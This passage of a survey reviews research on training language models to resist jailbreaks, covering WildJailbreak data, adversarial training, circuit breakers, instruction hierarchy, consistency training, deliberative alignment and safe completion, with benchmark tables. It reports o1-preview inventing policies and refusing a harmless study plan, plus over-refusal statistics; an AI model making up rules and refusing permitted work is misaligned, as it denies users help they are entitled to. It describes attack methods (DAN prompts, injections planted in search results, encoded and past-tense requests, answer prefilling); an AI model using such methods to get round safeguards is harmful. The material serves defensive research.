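To measure the data's effect, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on about 300,000 general examples, with or without examples from WildJailbreak. They first removed refusals from the general data because some of these responses began by refusing and then complied. The full safety mix added 50,000 of each kind of WildJailbreak example.

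The table gives attack success on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, over-refusal on 250 adversarial harmless ones, and attack success on a separate set of "Do Anything Now" prompts.

| Training data | Attack success | Over-refusal | "Do Anything Now" success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original general data, including its refusals | 60.4% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
| General data without refusals | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
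| The same, plus harmful examples only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| The same, plus plain examples only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| The same, plus adversarial examples only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| The same, plus all four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

Without refusals in its training data, the model complied with 1,420 of the 2,000 harmful prompts and refused 2 of the 250 harmless ones. After training on harmful examples alone, it complied with 4 harmful prompts but refused 136 harmless ones. Adding harmless examples, so that the data included all four kinds, raised the number of harmful prompts it complied with to 34 but cut refusals of harmless ones to 4.

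The researchers combine the two rates into one score:

accuracy = ½ × [(100 − attack success) + (100 − over-refusal)]

For harmful examples alone, the average of 99.8 and 45.6 is 72.7, only slightly better than the original data's 69.0. For all four kinds, the average is about 98.4.

Training on plain examples alone did little against disguised requests, which is consistent with refusals failing to generalise beyond the kinds of prompt in the safety data. A model trained only on adversarial examples was also somewhat weak against plain harmful requests, complying with 20.8% of them, compared with 3.1% for a model trained on the full mix.

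The main test's prompts came from the same generator as the training data. This is an important weakness because a model could do well partly by recognising how Mixtral and GPT-4 write jailbreaks. The researchers call these test sets "in-domain", and *ReSI* (2026), which trains on WildJailbreak, labels the test set "in-distribution".

The "Do Anything Now" prompts are a better test because people wrote them. Their success rate fell from 49.7% with the original training data to 14.0% with the full mix, still far above the 1.7% on the main test. Even this test isn't fully independent, since people had used "Do Anything Now" more than 2,000 times in WildChat, and the mined tactics very likely include some of its tricks.

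The harmless examples also seem to have helped against these jailbreaks. With the harmful examples alone, 36.7% of the jailbreaks succeeded, more than twice the rate for the full mix. If every prompt a model sees in this style is harmful, it may learn to refuse the style itself, which would protect it less against jailbreaks in other styles.

Another comparison shows that the responses in safety data matter. The researchers trained a model on older public safety data, including Anthropic's red-team conversations and the *Do Anything Now* collection. It complied with 66.0% of plain harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for the model trained without safety data. The researchers suspect that the preferred replies in some of these datasets were only better than a bad alternative, and so were poor examples to imitate.

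The safety data did little harm to ordinary use. Compared with the model trained without refusals, the model trained on the full mix scored 6.29 rather than 5.84 out of 10 on one general measure, while its win rate on another was 74.6% rather than 75.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed. In further runs, 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general ones, to score above 95% on a combined measure of safe and helpful behaviour.

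### WildJailbreak in later open models

The Allen Institute used the data in its own models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes these models, which are built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and gives the complete training recipe. The supervised fine-tuning data included 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, about 5% of the total. The next stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reused some of them.

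They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model without its safety data. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the safety data worked and did little harm elsewhere. But the experiment removed WildJailbreak together with two other datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the 18-point drop came from users' tactics.

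Some of the benefit disappeared later in training. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after training on preferences, and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model's average fell from 94.4 to 88.3. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with their tests, but they kept no safety test unseen during development, so all these scores may be somewhat too high.

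Olmo 3, the institute's next model family, also has WildJailbreak prompts in its supervised data, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues report how the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think performed on WildJailbreak's test set at each stage of training.

| Version of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 99.2% |
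| Final version 3.0 | 25.6% | 99.7% |
| Final version 3.1 | 71.7% | 92.3% |

If the larger model's supervised data resembled the smaller one's, training on WildJailbreak did not make it refuse most of WildJailbreak's own attacks. This differs greatly from the results in *WildTeaming at Scale*, though the two aren't directly comparable. The Olmo test counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if it is safe. The same supervised model scored 86.3% on a different test that judges whether the output is safe. The improvement in version 3.1 came with more refusals of harmless prompts. This tradeoff was much more extreme in K2-V2, a rival model in the same comparison, which refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

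Other researchers now use WildJailbreak as a standard source of safety data. *ReSI* draws its safety training prompts from it, and *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) feeds WildJailbreak prompts to a model and builds preference pairs from the answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 48,429 of its 69,454 public red-team requests, about 70%, from WildJailbreak, but it uses the plain versions, which GPT-4 wrote without users' tactics. Using the dataset therefore doesn't prove that users' attacks shaped the result.

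### Consent, privacy and release

Users in both logs agreed before they started chatting that their conversations could be published. Visitors to Zheng and colleagues' website had to accept terms of use that allowed their conversations to be released. WildChat's users first accepted an agreement on collecting, using and sharing their data, then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish it. The agreement covered research and product development. Few users can have expected a model to search their messages for jailbreak tactics, but the terms were broad enough to allow it.

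ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared online, does not meet this standard because those people never agreed to its release or its use in training. Earlier open models, including Vicuna, had relied on it, but Lambert and colleagues left it out for this reason and used WildChat instead.

Privacy remains a concern even when users consent, because they put personal details in their messages. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained such details. Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar information in ten languages. They also replaced each IP address with a code, and published the code with the user's country and state.

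Zhao and colleagues say nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, but they acknowledge that the codes could let researchers link conversations by the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations this way in a later, larger version of WildChat to study how people's habits change, and treats the results with caution. *WildVis* (2024) offers a public search tool for both logs and suggests, among other uses, examining the conversation patterns of particular users. If the software missed an identifying detail in one conversation, a reader might be able to connect that person with everything else under the same code, including any attacks or sexual fiction.

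WildJailbreak carries much less of this risk because models wrote its prompts, but the data can also help attackers. The researchers planned to restrict access to people who accepted their terms and gave a valid reason for needing it, and argued that the benefit to safety research far outweighed the added risk. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) have since used 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to produce 114,000 new jailbreak prompts for testing models.

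## Training objectives designed to resist jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

WildJailbreak gave models more attacks to learn from, but the training was ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. From 2024, researchers also changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. Some put an attacker inside the training loop. Others altered the model's internal activations, taught it to rank its instructions by priority, or trained it to answer a disguised request as it would answer the same request stated plainly.

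### An attacker inside the training loop

In its strict form, adversarial training alternates between two steps. An inner search looks for the version of a request that does the most damage to the current model, and an outer update changes the weights to reduce that damage. The idea comes from image recognition. For chatbots, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give an objective equivalent to this one:

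min_θ E_x [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} P_θ(harm | x′) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, and A(x) is the set of disguised versions of x that an attacker could make. P_θ(harm | x′) is the probability that the model helps when given the disguised version x′, and E_x is the average over all requests. The attacker picks the disguise most likely to get the model to help with each request, and training adjusts the weights to make the average probability of help in those worst cases as low as possible.

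Suppose a model helps with a certain request 20% of the time when it is phrased as role-play and 60% of the time when it is phrased in the past tense. The search picks the past tense, and training lowers the past-tense rate to 5%. The next search picks role-play, which now has the higher rate. A fixed dataset doesn't adapt to the model in this way, so it keeps including attacks that the model has already learned to refuse.

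The search is slow for text. According to Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the automatic search that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 needs about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their own method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them as training goes on:

1. The program draws eight attacks from the pool and runs five more steps of the search on each, against the current model.
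2. It updates the weights so that the model is less likely to begin the harmful answer and more likely to give a fixed refusal.
3. In the same update, it trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.
4. After every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool from scratch.

If t is the opening of a harmful answer, the loss for an attack x′ is:

L = −log(1 − P(t | x′)) − log P(refusal | x′)

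The first term trains the model to make the harmful opening less likely. It is about 2.3 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The second term trains the model to make the refusal more likely.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. They compared the result with Zephyr, a chat model also built from Mistral 7B.

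| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic search (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR, in which a model keeps revising its own attack | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a similar method | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted human-written jailbreaks much better than Zephyr, although it was not trained on them. Some of that gain may come from learning to refuse harmful requests in general, since Zephyr answered about two-thirds of harmful requests that used no jailbreak and R2D2 answered 14%. Attacks that another model wrote in fluent English worked nearly as well on R2D2 as on Zephyr, which is consistent with R2D2's later failure against past-tense requests. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack at once.

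They also tested six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences in robustness between families but no link between size and robustness within them, which suggests that training matters more than scale. Anthropic's red team, by contrast, had reported that models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew.

### Attacking activations instead of words

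An attacker who changes the words of a prompt has to try one replacement after another. Inside the model, each layer turns the prompt into activations, which are lists of numbers passed to the next layer. Because these numbers can change by tiny amounts, a program can directly calculate which small change would make a harmful answer more likely.

Latent adversarial training moves the inner search there. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the activations h at four layers, and the two steps become:

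- attacker: choose δ, up to a size limit, to minimise −log P(harmful answer | h + δ)
- model: choose θ to minimise −log P(refusal | h + δ)

The attacker can disturb only the part of the activations that belongs to the prompt. Most of these disturbances don't correspond to anything a user could type, but the researchers expected the training to carry over to real prompts. Activations represent more abstract features than words do, so one disturbance may stand in for many wordings.

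The method reduced attack success more than similar refusal training with no attacker. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, from 3.9% to 0.9% for the automatic search, and from 13.5% to 6.8% for attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. The full method also disturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words themselves, so not all of the gain came from disturbing the deeper layers. On Llama 2, the method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, and R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model.

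Sheshadri and colleagues report almost no over-refusal from their Llama 3 model, which answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble harmful ones. But those requests were probably too easy. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues later gave the released model XSTest's safe prompts, it answered only 53%, compared with 80% for the original Llama 3.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer, whereas refusal training and latent adversarial training teach it to refuse. They reasoned that the model has to pass through similar internal states to write harmful text, whatever prompt an attacker uses. Training that disrupts those states would therefore not require knowing the prompt in advance.

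Their method compares a model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, it turns the new activations r′ away from the direction of the old ones r. On ordinary text, it keeps the two as close as possible:

L = a × max(0, cos(r, r′)) on harmful text + b × ‖r − r′‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The max stops the training at a right angle, where the new activations have no component in the old direction. Training starts with all the weight on a, the part that disrupts harmful text, and ends with a and b equal.

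A model that already refuses harmful requests well may never enter the states that the method needs to disrupt, so the researchers removed the requests from the harmful set and kept only the harmful answers. The ordinary set contained general conversations, XSTest and, for Llama 3, some refusals, so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests. When attacked, a model trained this way may refuse, or it may start answering and become incoherent.

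The table gives attack success on Mistral 7B, with R2D2 for comparison.

| Attack | Ordinary chat model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Start of the answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

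R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers on the attack it had trained against, but clearly worse on the others shown. Circuit breakers also did less damage to ordinary conversation, scoring 7.53 out of 10 on a common test, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model and 6.00 for R2D2. On Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, but raised refusals of harmless WildChat prompts from 2.2% to 6.2%.

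Coverage still mattered, but the training data now had to cover harmful answers. The researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model did best on its own category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less than training on a broad one.

Zou and colleagues tested the method by attacking the embeddings directly, and reported attack success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to that attack, which contradicted the claim that the method holds against attacks of any kind. The attack requires access to the weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have but anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model.

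### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

OpenAI worked on a more general weakness, the tendency of models to give text from a user or a web page the same authority as their developer's instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) say that jailbreaks, direct and indirect prompt injections, and attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt prompted the work. This is a developer's own statement of motive, though it names only kinds of attack and no particular incident, such as a student's extraction of Bing's system prompt.

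The hierarchy ranks the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and last the text that tools return, such as search results. Developers have no separate rank in this version because they write the system message. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it agrees with the higher ones and ignore it if it conflicts, or refuse when it has no way to proceed. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

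The researchers used language models to generate examples of both kinds. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces (a poem, in Spanish, 20 lines long). They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In tasks such as translation or summarising, any instruction inside the text counts as part of the text. To create correct training answers for these tasks, the researchers told a model not to follow such instructions, discarded the answers that followed them anyway, and trained on the rest with the warning removed. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that planted instructions in search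 results.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without this data. They report improvements of up to 63% on their main tests, with the largest in resistance to revealing the system prompt. Training had excluded injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract passwords, and jailbreaks. Resistance to these attacks still improved by up to 34%, and by more than 30% for jailbreaks. Describing the ranks in the system message worked much less well than training the model on them.

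The researchers used real users' attacks as tests. These included jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, others known to have worked on ChatGPT, and attacks from Tensor Trust and Gandalf, two online games in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password or let them in.

The jailbreak result is harder to interpret than it first appears. At least some of the training data resembled jailbreaks, since one of the paper's examples of a conflicting instruction is a user telling the model that it is now DAN, and the researchers trained the model to refuse in such cases. The appendix also describes placing the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. If so, a model that had only learned to obey the higher rank would have followed the jailbreak. It seems more likely that the model had learned to resist that style of text in general. The over-refusal tests support this interpretation,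 because the model also got worse at answering harmless requests inside JailbreakChat prompts.

Later work adds ranks to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and its objective requires a wider gap between the right and wrong answers when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank.

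### The same answer with and without the disguise

Safety data goes out of date. If a company replaces curt refusals with partial answers, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, its old dataset still trains the new model to refuse curtly. The responses in that dataset may also come from an older, weaker model, and imitating them can make the new model worse at other tasks.

Consistency training avoids both problems by letting the model supply its own answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, researchers at Google DeepMind first recorded the model's answer y to a plain harmful request, which was usually a refusal. They then wrapped the request in a jailbreak and trained the model to give the same answer:

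L = −log P_θ(y | wrapped request)

A second version trains the model's activations instead of its words. The loss is the squared distance between the trained model's activations on the wrapped request and the original model's activations on the plain request, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, less susceptible to jailbreaks, and the one that trains on words worked better. The experiment doesn't show that Google trained any released model this way.

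Consistency training can only teach a model to treat disguised versions of a request the way it already treats the plain one. If the model answers the plain request harmfully, it learns to answer the disguised versions harmfully too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misbehaviour worse.

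### Wider coverage and refusals that last

Two years after R2D2, adversarially trained models still failed on rewordings as simple as putting a request in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, blame the outer part of the min-max formula. Earlier methods searched hard for attacks around each request in a small fixed set, but no such set covers all the ways people can ordinarily phrase a request.

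Distributional adversarial training uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, to generate prompts from harmful answers. The researchers gave the model a harmful answer and had it write 1,000 prompts that might have come before it. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and perturbed the embeddings of those prompts during training. The generated prompts and the perturbations address different weaknesses. An attack that tries many small random changes to a prompt succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3 trained without the perturbations and never succeeded on the version trained with them.

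At least one of five attacks worked on 36% of requests to the new Llama 3 model, compared with 77% for the best earlier method and 94% for both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. Nearly all of this advantage comes from a single attack, which, like the new method, uses a diffusion model to write prompts. The other four attacks had success rates of at most 4% against the best earlier method and up to 8% against the new one. The new model had thus learned to resist the kind of prompt it was trained on. The main comparison doesn't include past-tense requests.

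Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that latent methods are similarly narrow because the attacker usually aims at one fixed harmful answer. Their attacker looks for several disturbances at once and scores higher when these change the model's behaviour in different ways.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed how the model learns from an attack. Most methods train the model to produce a set refusal from the first word, so its refusals can stay shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. In adversarial self-distillation, the model receives an attack and writes its own answer. A frozen copy receives the same request without the attack and, at every point in that answer, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Qi and colleagues had used, between the attacked model's probabilities and the copy's.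 If the attacked model is halfway through a harmful answer and the copy would break off at that point, the training teaches the model to break off too. This method uses harmful openings that the model itself writes under attack, whereas Qi and colleagues' data augmentation used openings prepared in advance.

The researchers then tested several released models the same way, using 100 harmful requests and XSTest's safe prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

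| Training | PAIR | Prompts from a diffusion model | At least one attack | Safe prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 48% | 92% | 98% | 79.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 56% | 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

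(Circuit breakers had XSTest in their training data, so their score in the last column is not a fair test.)

The new method performed best by a wide margin, but its training pool contained every kind of attack in these tests, so only the requests were new. PAIR also had a far higher success rate against distributional training here than the 8% that Hu and colleagues measured, which shows how much results depend on how a tester runs the attack.

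Tests in which the tester supplied the opening of a harmful answer give better evidence that the method fixes the problem it was designed to fix. Given eight tokens of such an answer, the distributionally trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 no longer refused directly. It seldom complied, but it usually stopped abruptly or repeated itself. The self-distilled version still refused in a substantial share of cases. It also varied the wording of its refusals, while a single reply made up 99.7% of the distributionally trained version's 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests.

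Over-refusal remains the main drawback. The self-distilled Llama model refused more than half of the safe prompts, and the Qwen version answered only 31%, down from 84%. When asked how to stop a Python process, the Qwen model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. A Llama model trained without the harmless conversations refused every safe prompt after a single round.

### Attackers who adapt

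Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, or from standard attack programs that are not adapted to the particular defence, whereas people do adapt their attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human attackers who spread a jailbreak over several turns still defeated published defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to a defence broke many defences that had done well in fixed tests.

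Some newer work uses this kind of test. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each model they tested. Fixed jailbreaks worked on only 32% to 38% of requests to the three undefended models, while the trained attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of the harmful behaviours.

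They used the attacker to compare two forms of consistency training. Google DeepMind's version records the target answers before training starts. In the other, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a frozen copy that sees the plain request scores them token by token, much as in adversarial self-distillation. Fixed jailbreaks showed little difference between the two, succeeding at most 4% of the time on any model. The trained attacker succeeded on 12% and 4% of behaviours against two Qwen models trained with recorded answers, and on 0% and 1% when they were trained with new ones.

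On the third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the two forms resisted attacks about equally well, but training on recorded answers cut the model's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The paper's abstract gives an average defence rate of 87% with recorded answers, which would mean that 13% of attacks succeeded, but the attack success rates for the three models average about 5%. The attacker was a model with only 7 billion parameters and a fixed number of training rounds, so a stronger attacker, or one trained for longer, might well succeed more often.

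## Models trained to reason about safety policy, 2024 to 2026

In safety training, labellers or a reward model usually apply the developer's policy, and the model has to infer that policy from thousands of examples and scores. In December 2024, OpenAI published a method that teaches a model the text of the policy. OpenAI designed it for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before they answer and can use it to work out whether a request breaks a rule.

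### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for its o-series models, such as o1:

1. The researchers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it prompts sorted by safety category, such as privacy or illegal activity. The system prompt contains OpenAI's policy for that category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
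3. A judge, another model that can read the policy, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
4. The researchers delete the policy from the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Because the chains of thought cite the policy, the model learns both what it contains and how to apply it.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts without the policy in view. The judge, which still has the policy, provides the reward.

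Step 4 is a form of context distillation, which Meta had used for Llama 2. Meta trained its model only on the more careful answer, while OpenAI also trains its model on the reasoning that led to that answer.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a jailbreak in which a user asks how to take payments that the police can't trace, but encodes the request by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to trick it, considers the policy and refuses. In 2023, encoded requests had worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues attributed this to safety data that covered too few kinds of text. Once o1 has written out the request in plain English, its safety training on plain English requests should apply.

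If that works in general, a developer needs fewer examples of each disguise. It's unclear how many OpenAI used, because the company describes the training prompts only as "safety-categorized" and doesn't say in its announcement whether any were jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a chain of thought.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
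| Safe answers to a difficult set of harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe answers in toxic WildChat conversations | 94.5% | 98% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Tricks resisted by a maths tutor told not to reveal the solution | 33% | 95% |

In the first three rows, o1 gives safe answers more often and refuses slightly fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT, a public test that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks.

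The result in the last row is probably due largely to the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI trained o1 to follow and which now ranks developer messages between system and user messages. Here OpenAI does disclose that it trained a commercial model against a type of attack. The results were uneven, though. When the system message told the model not to output a certain phrase and a developer message tried to trick it into doing so, GPT-4o resisted 82% of the time and o1 only 70%.

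GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much the reasoning contributed. In the full paper, also called *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that fine-tuning on the chains of thought gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning refined its reasoning. These experiments separate the effects of the two training stages, but the model reasons about safety in both, so they don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the data.

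A model that recalls policies from memory can also invent them. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts for signs of deception. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one case, a user wanted a study plan, apparently for a university application in China, and the model refused on the grounds that writing one would be cheating. This is an odd new form of over-refusal, but it affected fewer than one response in a thousand.

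The method doesn't remove everything the model learned earlier, either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

### More reasoning with the same weights

Changing only how long a model reasons, while leaving its weights fixed, isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini this way, without adversarial training against the attacks in the study or giving the models any information about them.

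One test combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. The score for each request was the average safety of the worst 10% of responses. This roughly measures how safely a model responds to an attacker who already knows which three or four jailbreaks work best on that request. The models' scores rose almost steadily as they reasoned for longer.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers found 20 successful attacks at each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 attacks found at the other four.

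| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. The highest took the most attempts to break, but a skilled attacker still needed only about 23. The three levels in between were about equally hard to attack directly. Twenty attacks per level is a small sample.

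Reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model answered a question using a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. On some arithmetic tasks, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, because a model that hardly reasoned couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

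*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit outside OpenAI's models, in open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when the researchers controlled how long the models reasoned.

But reasoning doesn't seem to be a substitute for training on attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and that model size didn't explain the difference. Its hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the training data. If so, even light fine-tuning on attacks would make later reasoning more effective. This fits o1, which had already been through OpenAI's safety training when Zaremba and colleagues tested it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model without that training would gain from extra reasoning.

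### Where more reasoning doesn't help

Zaremba and colleagues also gave a language model up to 25 attempts to get a target model to reveal information relevant to a forbidden request, with feedback after each failure. The attacking model usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned.

Early on, the attacker tried removing the harmful intent from the request. In one example, it turned a question about hiding dangerous plans from other people into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer the reworded request, but the test's grader compared each answer with the original one. The researchers therefore blame a mismatch between the policy and the grader rather than a failure of robustness.

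Zaremba and colleagues are probably right that more reasoning wouldn't have helped, since the model's answer broke no rule. But an answer can comply with the policy and still be useful to the attacker. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think, but extra time doesn't close a loophole in the law.

Rewording requests in the past tense also made an attack more successful. The researchers filled the prompt with examples of a model complying, a known attack that relies on the model continuing the pattern. This attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time on past-tense versions, and more reasoning didn't clearly help. They again attribute this to ambiguity, because a question about how people once did something may be a legitimate question about history.

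An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. The researchers found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A developer can at least monitor for responses with suspiciously little reasoning.

Wu and colleagues found that when attackers can read a model's reasoning, robustness falls consistently as the model reasons for longer, presumably because a longer chain of thought has more places for forbidden details to appear. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of the reasoning, but this doesn't remove the problem completely. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), the summaries scored 95% for safety on the standard refusal test, while the models' answers scored 98% or more in nearly every category.

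### Safe completion

In its original form, deliberative alignment still trained models to either comply or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, where the information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a question about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like a technical exercise but refused the other, which asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. The model had learned to judge the intent behind the request, and a small change in wording changed its guess.

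Safe completion, the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's request. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match, so the model should refuse when its answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whenever the user seems to want instructions for wrongdoing. For example, it may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. It should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for is harmless.

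Fine-tuning works as in deliberative alignment, but with these three options instead of two. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, which is lower for more serious violations. If an answer with slightly too much detail scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, its reward is 0.45. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.6, so training would favour the overview.

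Yuan and colleagues asked people to compare answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, the two models differed only in their method of safety training.

| | Safe answers | More helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
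| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

(The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100% because reviewers could call a tie.)

These ratings are better evidence than OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores. For malicious requests, the automated scores rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but the grader gave a flat refusal the lowest possible score, so a model trained to add safety advice or alternatives was almost certain to score higher.

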